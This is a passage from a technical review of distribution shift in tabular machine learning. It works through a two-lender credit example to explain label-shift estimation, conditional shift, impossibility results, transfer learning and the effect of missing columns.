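| Covariate shift, 50% unstable jobs | 50% | 64% | 24.5% |
| Conditional shift, same applicants | 30% | 18.3% | 30.7% |

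Only the 110% is visibly wrong. With job status as the only column, label shift can produce any flagged share between 22.0% and 65.6%, so a share in that range cannot rule it out. With more columns, the analyst can check whether the reweighted source rows resemble the target rows in other respects. Lipton and colleagues suggest a kernel comparison for this.

An estimate of 110% also implies a negative weight on repayment. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because training with a negative weight would favor higher loss on those rows. This is sensible for small errors on rare classes, but it hides the clearest sign that the label shift assumption is wrong.

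If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the correction formula can be applied to its outputs without retraining. Retraining with A's loans weighted by class reduces the effective sample to 76% of the rows, and in a large network the weights may have little effect by the end of training.

### Estimating the shares by maximum likelihood

In 2002, Saerens and colleagues treated the inversion as the standard method and proposed an alternative based on expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm for fitting models with unobserved quantities, which here are the target outcomes. EM starts with the source class shares, corrects every target prediction with the formula, averages the corrected predictions to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. With 39.4% of B's applicants in unstable jobs, EM proceeds as follows.

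| Round | Default rate assumed | Corrected risk, stable | Corrected risk, unstable | Average over B's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 9.0% | 40.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 10.6% | 44.5% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 12.2% | 48.4% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 35.8% | 19.8% | 62.4% | 36.6% |
| Limit | 40.0% | 22.7% | 66.5% | 40.0% |

EM converges slowly here because job status only weakly predicts default. On an artificial dataset with 20 columns that separate the classes well, Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds. They warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood is concave, so any maximum that EM reaches is global. EM's estimate of the default rate always stays between 0% and 100%. If 70% of B's applicants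 had unstable jobs, for example, it would converge to 100%.

Saerens and colleagues also tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and applied them to test sets in which the rarer class made up 20% of cases.

| Table | EM estimate (truth 20%) | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true shares |
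|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Correcting the diabetes and liver predictions gained eight or nine points. The breast-cancer model gained little because most of its predicted probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, so changing the class shares moved few cases across the threshold. The researchers created these shifts by choosing how many cases of each class to include, which kept P(x|y) fixed. The results therefore measure how well the estimators work when the label shift assumption holds, but not how often it holds in practice.

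Correcting for label shift when the class shares have not changed can slightly reduce accuracy, which fell from 87.0% to 86.9% on the artificial dataset. Saerens and colleagues recommend first testing whether the new shares fit the target rows significantly better than the old ones. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood. If the shares have not changed, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one.

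### Why calibration matters so much

EM assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, while the inversion uses the model's errors measured on held-out rows. Suppose lender A's model is overconfident and gives stable applicants a risk of 5% and unstable ones 50%. Its average prediction at A, 18.5%, is still close to the actual default rate. But EM would estimate a default rate of about 34% at B, however many applications B received, while the inversion would still give the correct 40%. EM's estimate is too low because the model exaggerates how strongly job status separates defaulters from repayers, so under its probabilities a smaller rise in defaults is enough to account for the extra unstable applicants.

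Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the model on held-out source rows before running EM. Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides all the model's raw class scores by one number, which corrects general overconfidence. Their preferred variant, bias-corrected temperature scaling, also adds a constant for each class. With two classes, this is Platt scaling, a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds, which is easy to apply to a credit model.

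The comparison of the estimators used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the median squared error of the class weights, in thousandths, under the most severe shift tested, with 8,000 images.

| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 0.22 | 1.04 |

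EM's error was almost nine times that of the inversion without calibration, but only about a fifth of it when the calibration included class constants. A regularised version of the inversion still did better than EM under mild shift on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On retinal photographs, when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM improved accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and 4.6 with it.

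Alexandari and colleagues set the source class shares, p(y), to the average calibrated prediction on held-out rows instead of the observed class frequencies. If a model's average prediction at A were 25% when 18.3% of borrowers defaulted, EM with the observed frequency would estimate a rise in the default rate even on new rows from A. Using the average prediction prevents this error.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why calibrated maximum likelihood usually performs best. They prove that its estimate converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated for all classes jointly and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. Part of the error comes from the limited number of target rows, m, and shrinks as 1/√m, while the rest is proportional to the miscalibration and does not shrink with more rows.

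Garg and colleagues describe inverting the confusion matrix as a crude form of calibration, because it gives every row with the same predicted class the same probability. This loses no information when job status is the only column. But with a continuous risk score, it treats an applicant just above the threshold the same as one far above it. On simulated data and images, they measured squared errors 2 to 10 times lower for calibrated maximum likelihood than for the inversion. The advantage disappeared when they gave maximum likelihood the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix.

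*ELSA* (2023) aims for similar accuracy without a separate calibration step. Zhang and colleagues instead count the predicted classes of the most confident rows, then go through the remaining rows in order of confidence. They correct each row's prediction using the counts so far, then add its most likely class to the counts. This method requires only that the top class be right after correction, and it beat EM on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. It suits credit risk less well because Lender A's model is most confident about stable applicants and predicts that all of them will repay, so the count of defaulters would start and remain at zero.

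### When the classes themselves change

P(x|y) rarely stays exactly the same. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of Covid-19, where the share of positive tests changed while treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself were also changing. In their definition of relaxed label shift, P(y) can change freely, but the distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) must stay below a small limit for every class. This limit is hard to verify from finite samples, so their benchmark uses naturally different datasets and varies the class shares by resampling.

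The RLSbench benchmark contains 560 source and target pairs from 14 datasets, two of them tabular (a census income table and hospital readmissions). Many popular adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target rows to adjust a model, were less accurate than the unadapted model when class shares changed greatly. Three steps improved these methods: balancing the source classes, balancing the target by predicted class during training, and finally reweighting the outputs by the estimated target shares. Together they often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy under large changes and made less than half a point of difference when the shares stayed the same.

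In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in simulated two-column data with pure label shift. An unadapted model was right 85% of the time and most reweighting methods did about as well, but three optimal transport methods reached only 57% to 60%. Optimal transport moves the source rows onto the target rows at the lowest total distance. When one class is more common in the target than in the source, some source rows of the other class have to move into its region, where their labels are wrong.

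Other recent work allows more specific departures. In *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), the class shares can change differently for different values of some columns z, while the distribution of the remaining columns given y and z stays fixed. The correction becomes

q(y|x, z) ∝ [q(y|z)/p(y|z)] p(y|x, z)

If z is the applicant's region, the default rate can double in a mining district and stay the same elsewhere. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) drops the requirement that every target class occur in the source. In its simulations, a fifth of the target rows belong to a new class, and the method estimates the new class's share along with those of the other classes. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the distribution of inputs within each class to change in ways limited by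 a chosen set of functions.

Some such limit is necessary because, if defaulters at B could have any mix of jobs, a 39.4% share of applicants with unstable jobs would be compatible with almost any default rate.

### Continuous outcomes

Lenders may want to predict the amount lost on a loan instead of whether it defaults. The weight ω(y) = q(y)/p(y) is then a function with a value for every possible loss, and no confusion matrix can list them all. Under label shift it satisfies

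q(x)/p(x) = ∫ ω(y) p(y|x) dy

The analyst can estimate the left side with a domain classifier, estimate p(y|x) from the source data, and then solve for ω. *ReTaSA* (2024) shows that the solution is unique only if no nonzero function of y averages to zero at every x. This condition fails if job status is the only feature, because its two values give only two equations for infinitely many unknowns.

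Even with a unique solution, the equation is ill-posed, meaning that small errors in its left-hand side can cause large errors in ω. Because the integral averages over many values of y, a smooth weight function and a sharply peaked one can imply almost the same input distribution. In *Learning under Target Shift*, Liu and Guo (2026) stabilise the solution by penalising complicated functions and prove the first optimal finite-sample rate for estimating ω. The error shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι measures how smooth ω is relative to what the inputs reveal about y. At ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed number of classes.

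Liu and Guo also show that a regression trained with the estimated weights can learn as fast as ordinary kernel regression if enough rows are available to estimate ω. With too few rows, errors in the weights dominate. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) finds that if the weights remain wrong, the regression converges to the wrong function, and adding more training rows does not remove the bias.

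## Conditional shift and the need for labels from the target

Label shift changes P(y|x) by multiplying every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, and lender B's unlabelled applications are enough to estimate that factor. Conditional shift in general can change the odds by different amounts for different applicants. For example, risk can rise steeply for applicants with stable jobs and hardly at all for the rest. Detecting such a change usually requires outcomes from the target.

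### The error that more source data cannot remove

Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the average outcome at inputs x in the source and in the target. For the lenders, these are the true default risks at A and at B. The squared error of any model f on target rows splits into two parts:

E_Q[(y − f(x))²] = E_Q[(y − f_Q(x))²] + E_Q[(f(x) − f_Q(x))²]

The cross term vanishes because y − f_Q(x) averages zero at every x. The first part is noise that no model can remove with these columns, and the second is the model's excess error. With ever more rows from A, a flexible model converges to f_P, so its excess error at B converges to

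E_Q[(f_P(x) − f_Q(x))²]

In the conditional-shift version of lender B, the risk for the 70% of applicants with stable jobs is 25% instead of 9%, and the risk for the other 30% is 44% instead of 40%. The excess error is 0.7 × 0.16² + 0.3 × 0.04² = 0.0184, which corresponds to a typical error of 13.6 percentage points in the estimated risk. Adding another million loans from A or reweighting A's loans would not reduce this error, because the estimated rates would stay at 9% and 40%.

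A similar limit holds for the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound which, with unlimited source data, becomes

target error ≤ source error + E_P|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| + distance between the input distributions

The lenders' applicants have the same jobs, so the last term is zero. The middle term is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 4 = 12.4 points. Predicting that everyone repays is wrong for 18.3% of A's borrowers, so the bound is 30.7%, which equals the error at B.

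A model's error can be higher on the target even when no better model exists. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, therefore compare the source model's target error with that of the best model for the target, and call the proportional difference relative regret. For yes-or-no predictions at lender B, relative regret is zero, because both of B's true risks are below 50% and the best rule is still to predict repayment for everyone. For squared error, it is 9%. The difference matters if B refuses applicants whose risk exceeds 20%, because A's model estimates a 9% risk for every stable applicant and would accept them all.

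### Why the relation changes

Differences in policy or behaviour can cause conditional shift. Reddy and colleagues give the example of food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states, so households with the same details can have different chances of receiving them. If B collects instalments automatically on payday, its salaried borrowers may miss fewer payments than similar borrowers did at A.

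The two tables may also define the outcome differently. If a default means 90 days without payment in A but 30 in B, B will contain more defaults even if the borrowers are identical. If the payment histories for A are still available, an analyst can recompute A's outcomes under B's definition and retrain the model, possibly without any outcomes from B. The analyst should therefore check the definitions before applying any statistical correction.

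Unrecorded variables are probably the most common cause of conditional shift in tabular data. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the large accuracy losses they measured when moving models between places to conditional shift, and they suspect that missing columns cause it.

The way rows are selected for the source table can also distort the relation. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) split each of 200 tables in half and kept one half as test data. From the other half they selected rows that strengthened, weakened or reversed a chosen column's coefficient in a linear model. Across about 15,500 such samples, standard models' ROC-AUC on classification tasks was on average 0.18 to 0.24 lower than when they were trained on representative rows. These averages don't represent typical convenience samples, because the researchers had discarded samples that reduced performance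 by less than 0.1.

Held-out rows from the distorted samples would contain the same false relation, so a model validated on them would appear to work. Simpler models were no safer. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, lost 0.425 of R² (the share of variance explained), which left less than 0.10.

### What unlabelled target rows cannot show

Suppose B's applicants have the same mix of jobs as A's, and the risk of those with stable jobs is either 9%, as at A, or 25%. The applications look the same in both cases, so any method that uses only A's loans and B's applications must give the same estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least eight percentage points in one of them.

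Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this problem can remain under assumptions that seem to exclude it. In their setting, a method receives labelled source rows and unlabelled target rows and tries to match the best classifier in some class H, such as all rules with a single income cut-off. They consider three assumptions:

- The inputs are similar. For every region in which two classifiers in H disagree, the source and the target have nearly the same share of rows there.
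- A shared classifier exists. Some member of H has low error on both tables, so the smallest possible sum of the two errors, λ, is close to zero.
- The change is covariate shift.

Similar inputs and a classifier that works well on both datasets are together enough for transfer, even when the model is trained only on the source. If only one of these conditions holds, adding the assumption of covariate shift does not make it enough.

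Similar inputs are not enough for a model to transfer, even when the covariate shift assumption holds. Suppose A's applicants all have incomes that are an odd number of pounds and all repay, while B's all have even incomes and all default. Any income range contains nearly the same share of both groups, so the inputs are similar. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because the two tables have no income in common at which P(y|x) could differ. But a model trained on A has only seen applicants who repay, so it is wrong about everyone at B.

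A second example concerns a shared classifier with dissimilar inputs. Suppose applicants have scores between 0 and 1. A's scores are spread evenly, and its applicants default if they score between 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise repay. The model must use a single cut-off, predicting repayment below it and default above it. The best cut-off for A is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of its applicants. All of B's applicants score above 0.9. If they repay, as A's top scorers do, A's model is wrong about all of them and importance weighting corrects every prediction. But if they default, A's model is already right and weighting makes every prediction wrong. A's loans and B's applications are identical in the two cases, so they cannot show which case holds.

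If the top scorers default, the shift is conditional, but Ben-David and colleagues restore covariate shift by giving the top scorers at the two lenders alternating values, as in the income example. They prove that under either insufficient pair of assumptions, any method, however large the samples, has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more on some target.

One objection is that real tables overlap. Ben-David and colleagues answer that giving each missing value a tiny probability creates overlap without changing the phenomenon, since assuming covariate shift helps only if the same inputs occur repeatedly. This reply is convincing for tables with many detailed columns, where no two rows match, but weak for job status, which has only two values, each of which A has observed hundreds of times. The income example also depends on risk jumping between adjacent pounds, so assuming that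 risk changes smoothly would rule it out.

Each way around the theorems therefore adds information. With sufficient overlap and repeated or smooth inputs, the covariate shift assumption becomes useful and importance weighting can work. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled target rows help in some settings, although the total number of rows required can increase without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

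Transfer also works if the inputs are similar and one classifier predicts well on both datasets, but λ includes that classifier's error on the target, so checking this assumption requires target outcomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the best shared classifier is bad, and λ is therefore large, no alignment of the inputs can guarantee a small target error. The remaining option is to use some labels from the target.

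### When a biased rate beats a noisy one

Suppose applicants with stable jobs default at a rate of 9% at lender A and 17% at lender B. B can estimate its rate using A's rate, which has a squared bias of 0.08² = 0.0064, or the default rate among its own m finished loans to such applicants, which has a variance of 0.17 × 0.83/m = 0.141/m. The two errors are equal at m = 0.141/0.0064 ≈ 22, so A's rate is the better estimate until B has more than about 22 such loans.

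A weighted average of the two does better than either. With weight w on A's rate, which A has enough loans to know almost exactly, the expected squared error is

w² × 0.0064 + (1 − w)² × 0.141/m

and the best weight is w = (0.141/m) / (0.0064 + 0.141/m). The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points.

| B's finished loans to stable applicants | A's rate alone | B's average alone | Best weight on A's rate | Best weighted average |
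|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 82% | 7.2 |
| 22 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 18% | 3.4 |
| 500 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 4% | 1.6 |

Borrowing from A helps most when B has few loans, and by 500 loans the gain is negligible. Too much borrowing causes negative transfer. By the formula, a weighted average beats B's own average only if the weight on A is less than twice the optimal weight. With 100 loans from B, that limit is 36%. Pooling them with 700 of A's loans gives A a weight of 87.5% and raises the typical error to about 7 points, from 3.8 with B's loans alone.

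The analyst does not know the bias and has to estimate it from the same few loans. At 22 loans, the true difference of eight points is only one standard error, so it is easy to mistake for chance. It would take about 88 loans for the same difference to equal two standard errors. Borrowing can therefore help most when the sample is small, which is also when the analyst has the least evidence about whether it is safe.

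The same trade-off applies to whole models. Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, minimise a mixture of the two errors, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. If a fraction β of all labelled rows comes from the target, the part of their bound due to sampling is proportional to

√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))

while the penalty for the difference between the tables is proportional to 1 − α. Simple pooling sets α = β, which makes the square root equal to 1 but leaves nearly the full penalty if target rows are scarce. Using only the target removes the penalty and raises the square root to √(1/β). With 20,000 source rows and 32 target rows, that is about 25. The best α lies between these extremes and moves towards 1 as the difference between the tables grows.

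### Recalibration, offsets and fine-tuning

Recalibration keeps the source model and uses target labels to estimate one or two numbers. The simplest version adds a constant to every log-odds, as in the LendingClub example. In the original conditional-shift version of lender B, the constant that matches the overall default rate of 30.7% raises the two estimated risks from 9% to 18% and from 40% to 60%. The true risks are 25% and 44%. The average is now right and the excess error falls from 0.0184 to 0.0109, but the estimate for unstable applicants is now 16 points too high, when before it was four points too low.

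Platt scaling also estimates a slope. Here a slope of 0.45 recovers both risks exactly, because two parameters are enough to fit two groups. With more columns, recalibration can stretch or compress the model's scores but cannot reorder applicants unless the slope is negative. It suits a shift that weakens all the predictors together, but fails if one column no longer predicts the outcome and the others still do.

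An offset model lets the correction depend on x. In the version that Jocteur and colleagues adapt to estimate treatment effects, the analyst trains a model on the source, computes its errors on the labelled target rows and trains a second model to predict those errors. The analyst then adds the predicted errors to the source outcomes and trains a final model on the corrected source rows and the target rows. If stable applicants default eight percentage points more often at B, each of A's stable loans gets an extra 0.08, so the outcomes become numbers instead of classes. The method works well when the difference between the tables is simpler than the full relation between x and the outcome, because a simple function needs fewer labels. Jocteur and colleagues assume that both tables have the same input distribution and suggest matching the inputs first if they do not.

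Fine-tuning instead resumes training of the source model on target rows, usually with small steps. Its effect is easiest to see with one parameter. Start at A's rate of 9%, let ȳ be the average of B's outcomes, and move a fraction η of the remaining distance towards ȳ at each step. After k steps the estimate is

ȳ + (1 − η)^k × (0.09 − ȳ)

which is a weighted average with weight (1 − η)^k on A's rate. With η = 0.1, seven steps leave a weight of 48%, close to the best value for 22 loans, and 44 steps leave 1%. The number of steps and their size therefore determine how much the model borrows, and an analyst needs some further target labels to choose them. In a neural network, freezing some of the layers also limits how far the model can move. For boosted trees, the closest equivalent is to add a few trees fitted to the source model's errors on target rows.

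### Shrinking the target coefficients towards the source

Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, make explicit how much the target model borrows from the source. Their method builds on the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. The method assumes that the absolute differences between the target coefficients β and the source coefficients w add up to at most h. A small h allows a large change in a few coefficients or small changes in many, but not large changes in all of them.

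When the analyst knows which sources are similar enough, the method has two steps:

1. Fit a Lasso to the source and target rows together, which gives precise but biased coefficients ŵ.
2. Using only the target rows, fit a second Lasso to the errors that ŵ leaves. This gives a correction δ̂, and the final coefficients are ŵ + δ̂.

The penalty in the second step shrinks the correction, so a coefficient keeps its pooled value unless the target rows give good reason to change it. For n₀ target rows, n_A source rows and p columns, of which s matter, the squared error of the coefficients is of order

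s log p/(n_A + n₀) + min{s log p/n₀, h√(log p/n₀), h²}

The first term is the error from learning the common part from all the rows. The second is the error from learning the difference from target rows alone, and more source data does not reduce it. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. A Lasso fitted to the target alone has an error of order s log p/n₀.

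Suppose the lenders want to predict the amount lost on a loan from 200 columns, of which 20 matter. A has 10,000 loans and B has 200. Ignoring constants, the Lasso fitted to B's loans alone has an error of 0.53.

| Total difference in coefficients, h | Common part | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.326 | 0.336 |

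Once h exceeds about 3.3, the formula does not guarantee any gain over using B's loans alone. The proof also assumes that h is fairly small, so it does not rule out harm from a very different source.

Trans-Lasso, the full method, adds that protection and can choose among several sources. It sets aside half of the target rows and uses the other half to rank the sources by how much they appear to differ from the target. It then fits the two-step model with no sources, with the most similar one, with the two most similar, and so on, and combines these models according to their errors on the rows it set aside. Because one candidate uses no source data, a misleading source can do only limited damage. The added error is of order log K/n₀ for K sources, although the fallback model is fitted to only half of the target labels. Li and colleagues applied the method to gene expression, where borrowing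 data from other tissues improved predictions in the target tissue.

### Language-model embeddings and 32 target labels

These methods learn the change from target rows alone. A language model might reduce the number of target rows needed, because its training text contains information about how incomes, jobs and places are related. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a large scale in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each row of a census table as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". The language model e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct converted the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and a small neural network made predictions from the embedding.

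The tasks were to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, had stayed at the same address for a year, or had public health insurance. Each task had 2,550 pairs of US source and target regions, or 7,650 across all three, with 20,000 training rows from each source. Zeng and colleagues compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations. They used 32 labelled target rows to choose each model's settings and another 32 to fine-tune the small network, leaving the language model unchanged. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

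The table shows how often the embedding method came first, counting only pairs in which the best method led by more than one point.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 32 target rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the conditional shift was strong. On the insurance task, it added 1.2 points on average over all pairs, but 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shift. On those 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points, though the embeddings had done worse than the original columns without fine-tuning. The comparison with XGBoost somewhat favours the embeddings, because the fine-tuned network used 64 target labels and XGBoost used 32.

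Zeng and colleagues also tried using all 64 labels to choose settings. On the address and insurance tasks, this was clearly worse than dividing the labels equally, and on income it was about as good. Updating the whole network and updating a small set of added parameters gave similar results. Adding an embedding of each state's Wikipedia text on its economy helped on the insurance task but reduced scores on the address task.

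The study used only one language model to make the embeddings. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, repeated part of the income experiment with that model and three others, training on California and testing on five other places. Many of the resulting classifiers predicted the same class for everyone. With the original embeddings, 34 of 96 neural-network configurations did this on both California and Puerto Rico, and with each of the other three, between 12 and 33 did. Such classifiers can seem accurate in Puerto Rico, where most people earn less than $50,000.

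Mattioli and colleagues gave the models trained on embeddings the same settings as those trained on the original columns, although models with 4,096 inputs may need different settings. Choosing settings by macro F1 on 32 target labels, as Zeng and colleagues did, would tend to reject a model that predicts only one class. The failures therefore show how much the 2024 gains depend on tuning, but do not refute them. The ranking of the four language models also varied between places, and the one ranked lowest on a general embedding leaderboard often did best.

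Later work suggests that embeddings contain useful information but do not replace labels. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) tested, without any shift, a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar rows. When labels were few, it did much better with embeddings than with the original columns, but still performed poorly without further adaptation.

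Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested more directly whether a language model can recognise a false relation. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the coefficients from 300 of their distorted samples and asked which looked suspicious. Across these samples, the five it ranked highest included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guesses. It did best when the distortion had exaggerated a coefficient (42.7%) and worst when it had weakened one (32.7%). At this accuracy, a language model can suggest which columns to investigate, but the analyst still needs target outcomes to estimate the correct coefficients.

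## How missing columns turn one kind of shift into another

A missing column can make borrowers at two lenders seem to behave differently when they behave alike. Suppose that at both lenders, an applicant with a stable job has a 5% risk of default if their debt is low and a 25% risk if it is high. At lender A, 20% of applicants with stable jobs have high debt, so the group's default rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. At lender B, 60% have high debt, so the rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%. An analyst who has only job status sees a conditional shift, even though debt affects default the same way at both lenders.

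### Averaging over the missing column

Write s for the shared columns and u for a column that at least one table lacks. The law of total probability gives

q(y|s) = Σ_u q(y|s,u) q(u|s)

The risk at s is an average of the risks at each value of u, weighted by how common that value is among target rows with the same s. The same formula holds for the source, with p in place of q. If the change is covariate shift on all the columns, then q(y|s,u) = p(y|s,u), and subtracting one formula from the other leaves

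q(y|s) − p(y|s) = Σ_u p(y|s,u) [q(u|s) − p(u|s)]

For a column u with two values, 0 and 1, this is the effect of u multiplied by the change in the share of rows with u = 1. High debt adds 20 percentage points to the risk of default and its share rises by 40 points, so the default rate rises by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. The shift is therefore a covariate shift when all the columns are included, but a conditional shift when only the shared ones are.

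Importance weighting on job status leaves the estimated default rate for stable applicants at 9%, because weighting doesn't correct conditional shift. If debt is in both tables, the weights for stable applicants are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 with low debt and 0.6/0.2 = 3 with high debt, and the weighted default rate among A's stable loans is 17%. Adding the debt column turns the conditional shift back into a covariate shift, which weighting can correct, but the weights halve the effective sample size and make the estimate less precise.

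### When weighting on the shared columns is valid

Weighting on s requires that q(y|s) = p(y|s) and that the source have rows wherever the target does. If covariate shift holds on s and u together, either of two conditions guarantees the equality:

- u does not help to predict y once s is known.
- At each value of s, u has the same distribution in both tables.

The second condition allows the overall share of applicants with high debt to differ between lenders, as long as job status accounts for the difference. Suppose 20% of stable and 60% of unstable applicants have high debt at both lenders. If 30% of applicants are stable at B and 70% at A, high debt is more common at B (48% against 32%), but weighting on job status is still valid. The changes in the sum can also cancel by coincidence, though an analyst has no reason to expect that.

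If only lender A records debt, A's loans can show whether debt predicts default among applicants with the same job status. Checking whether such applicants have different debts at lender B requires debt data from B but no loan outcomes. B could ask 100 applicants with stable jobs about their debts. If 60 report high debt, A's default rates for stable applicants, 5% with low debt and 25% with high debt, imply a rate of 17% at B, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Waiting for 100 of these loans to finish would give a standard error of 3.8 points. The survey is quicker and more precise, but its estimate is right only if debt has the same effect on default at both lenders. Without the survey, the same assumption limits B's rate for stable applicants to between 5% and 25%.

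If only B records debt, the analyst can check neither condition, because A's loans cannot be used to test whether debt matters and B has no outcomes yet. Some methods try to fill in the missing column or work around it, but they need further assumptions about how it relates to the other columns.

### Two columns left out of census data

Cai and colleagues deliberately created this problem in a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on West Virginia census records without the education column. The model was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

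Liu and colleagues had a harder task, because they did not know which column was missing. They trained XGBoost on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Using a decomposition, they attributed 89% of the fall to a change in P(y|x). This relation between features and income had changed most for college graduates in fields such as business and education. Jobs in these fields usually depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers went back to the census survey and added a column for English proficiency. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the fall from California shrank to 2.1 points. All 22 algorithms they tested did better in Puerto Rico with the new column.

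Adding the same column gave no significant gain in South Dakota, where the Californian model had also lost substantial accuracy. Under the formula, a missing column causes a shift only if its distribution changes among otherwise similar people. This may explain the result, since most South Dakotans speak English. Their incomes probably differ from those of similar Californians for other reasons, such as local wages.

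Adding a column for English proficiency raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so an analyst choosing columns by their value on the source data would probably have left it out. Liu and colleagues found it by comparing how the outcome related to the columns in California and Puerto Rico, which required outcomes from Puerto Rico.

The experiment does not establish that language skills explain the lower incomes. Most people in Puerto Rico earn less than $50,000, so any column that leads the model to predict low incomes there will tend to raise accuracy. Poor English could do this by acting as a marker for people who face other disadvantages in California. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The West Virginia experiment is better evidence for the mechanism because the researchers knew which column they had removed.

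Liu and colleagues argue that conditional shift is more common in tables than in images or text. Missing columns could explain this difference, because a photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to label it, while a row of nine census columns leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

### Hidden causes of both inputs and outcome

Debt changed the risk of stable applicants without changing who had a stable job. Many missing variables affect the recorded columns as well as the outcome, and these are called hidden confounders. Reddy and colleagues use causal graphs to show how a change in the distribution of a hidden variable U appears in the recorded data:

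- If U affects only the outcome, and the outcome affects the inputs, the result is label shift.
- If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs affect the outcome, the result is covariate shift.
- If U affects both, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change together.

For example, suppose some applicants live in strong local economies and others in weak ones. In strong economies, 80% of applicants have stable jobs, and the default rate is 5% for those with stable jobs and 30% for those without. In weak economies, 40% have stable jobs, and the corresponding default rates are 20% and 50%. These figures are the same at both lenders. The lenders differ only in the share of their applicants who live in strong economies, which is 80% at A and 30% at B.

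| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable share of applicants | 72% | 52% |
| Default rate, stable jobs | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Default rate, unstable jobs | 38.6% | 47.5% |
| Overall default rate | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| Stable share of defaulters | 30.8% | 23.0% |
| Stable share of repayers | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Every row differs, so neither weighting on job status nor a label-shift correction would recover B's risks. If both tables had a column for the local economy, the change would be plain covariate shift.

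Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, prove a similar result for diagnosis, where the disease affects the test reading. Body mass index, for example, affects both a patient's electrocardiogram and the chance of a thickened heart muscle. If only the distribution of body mass index changes, the probability of disease given both the reading and the index stays the same, but the probability given the reading alone generally changes. In one simulation, a high reading indicated disease in one group of patients and health in the other. A model trained without the group column, on data where the second group made up 40% of patients, did worse than chance once that group exceeded 80%. The shift did not hurt the performance of a model that had the column. In another simulation, the group mattered little, and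 leaving it out barely affected performance.

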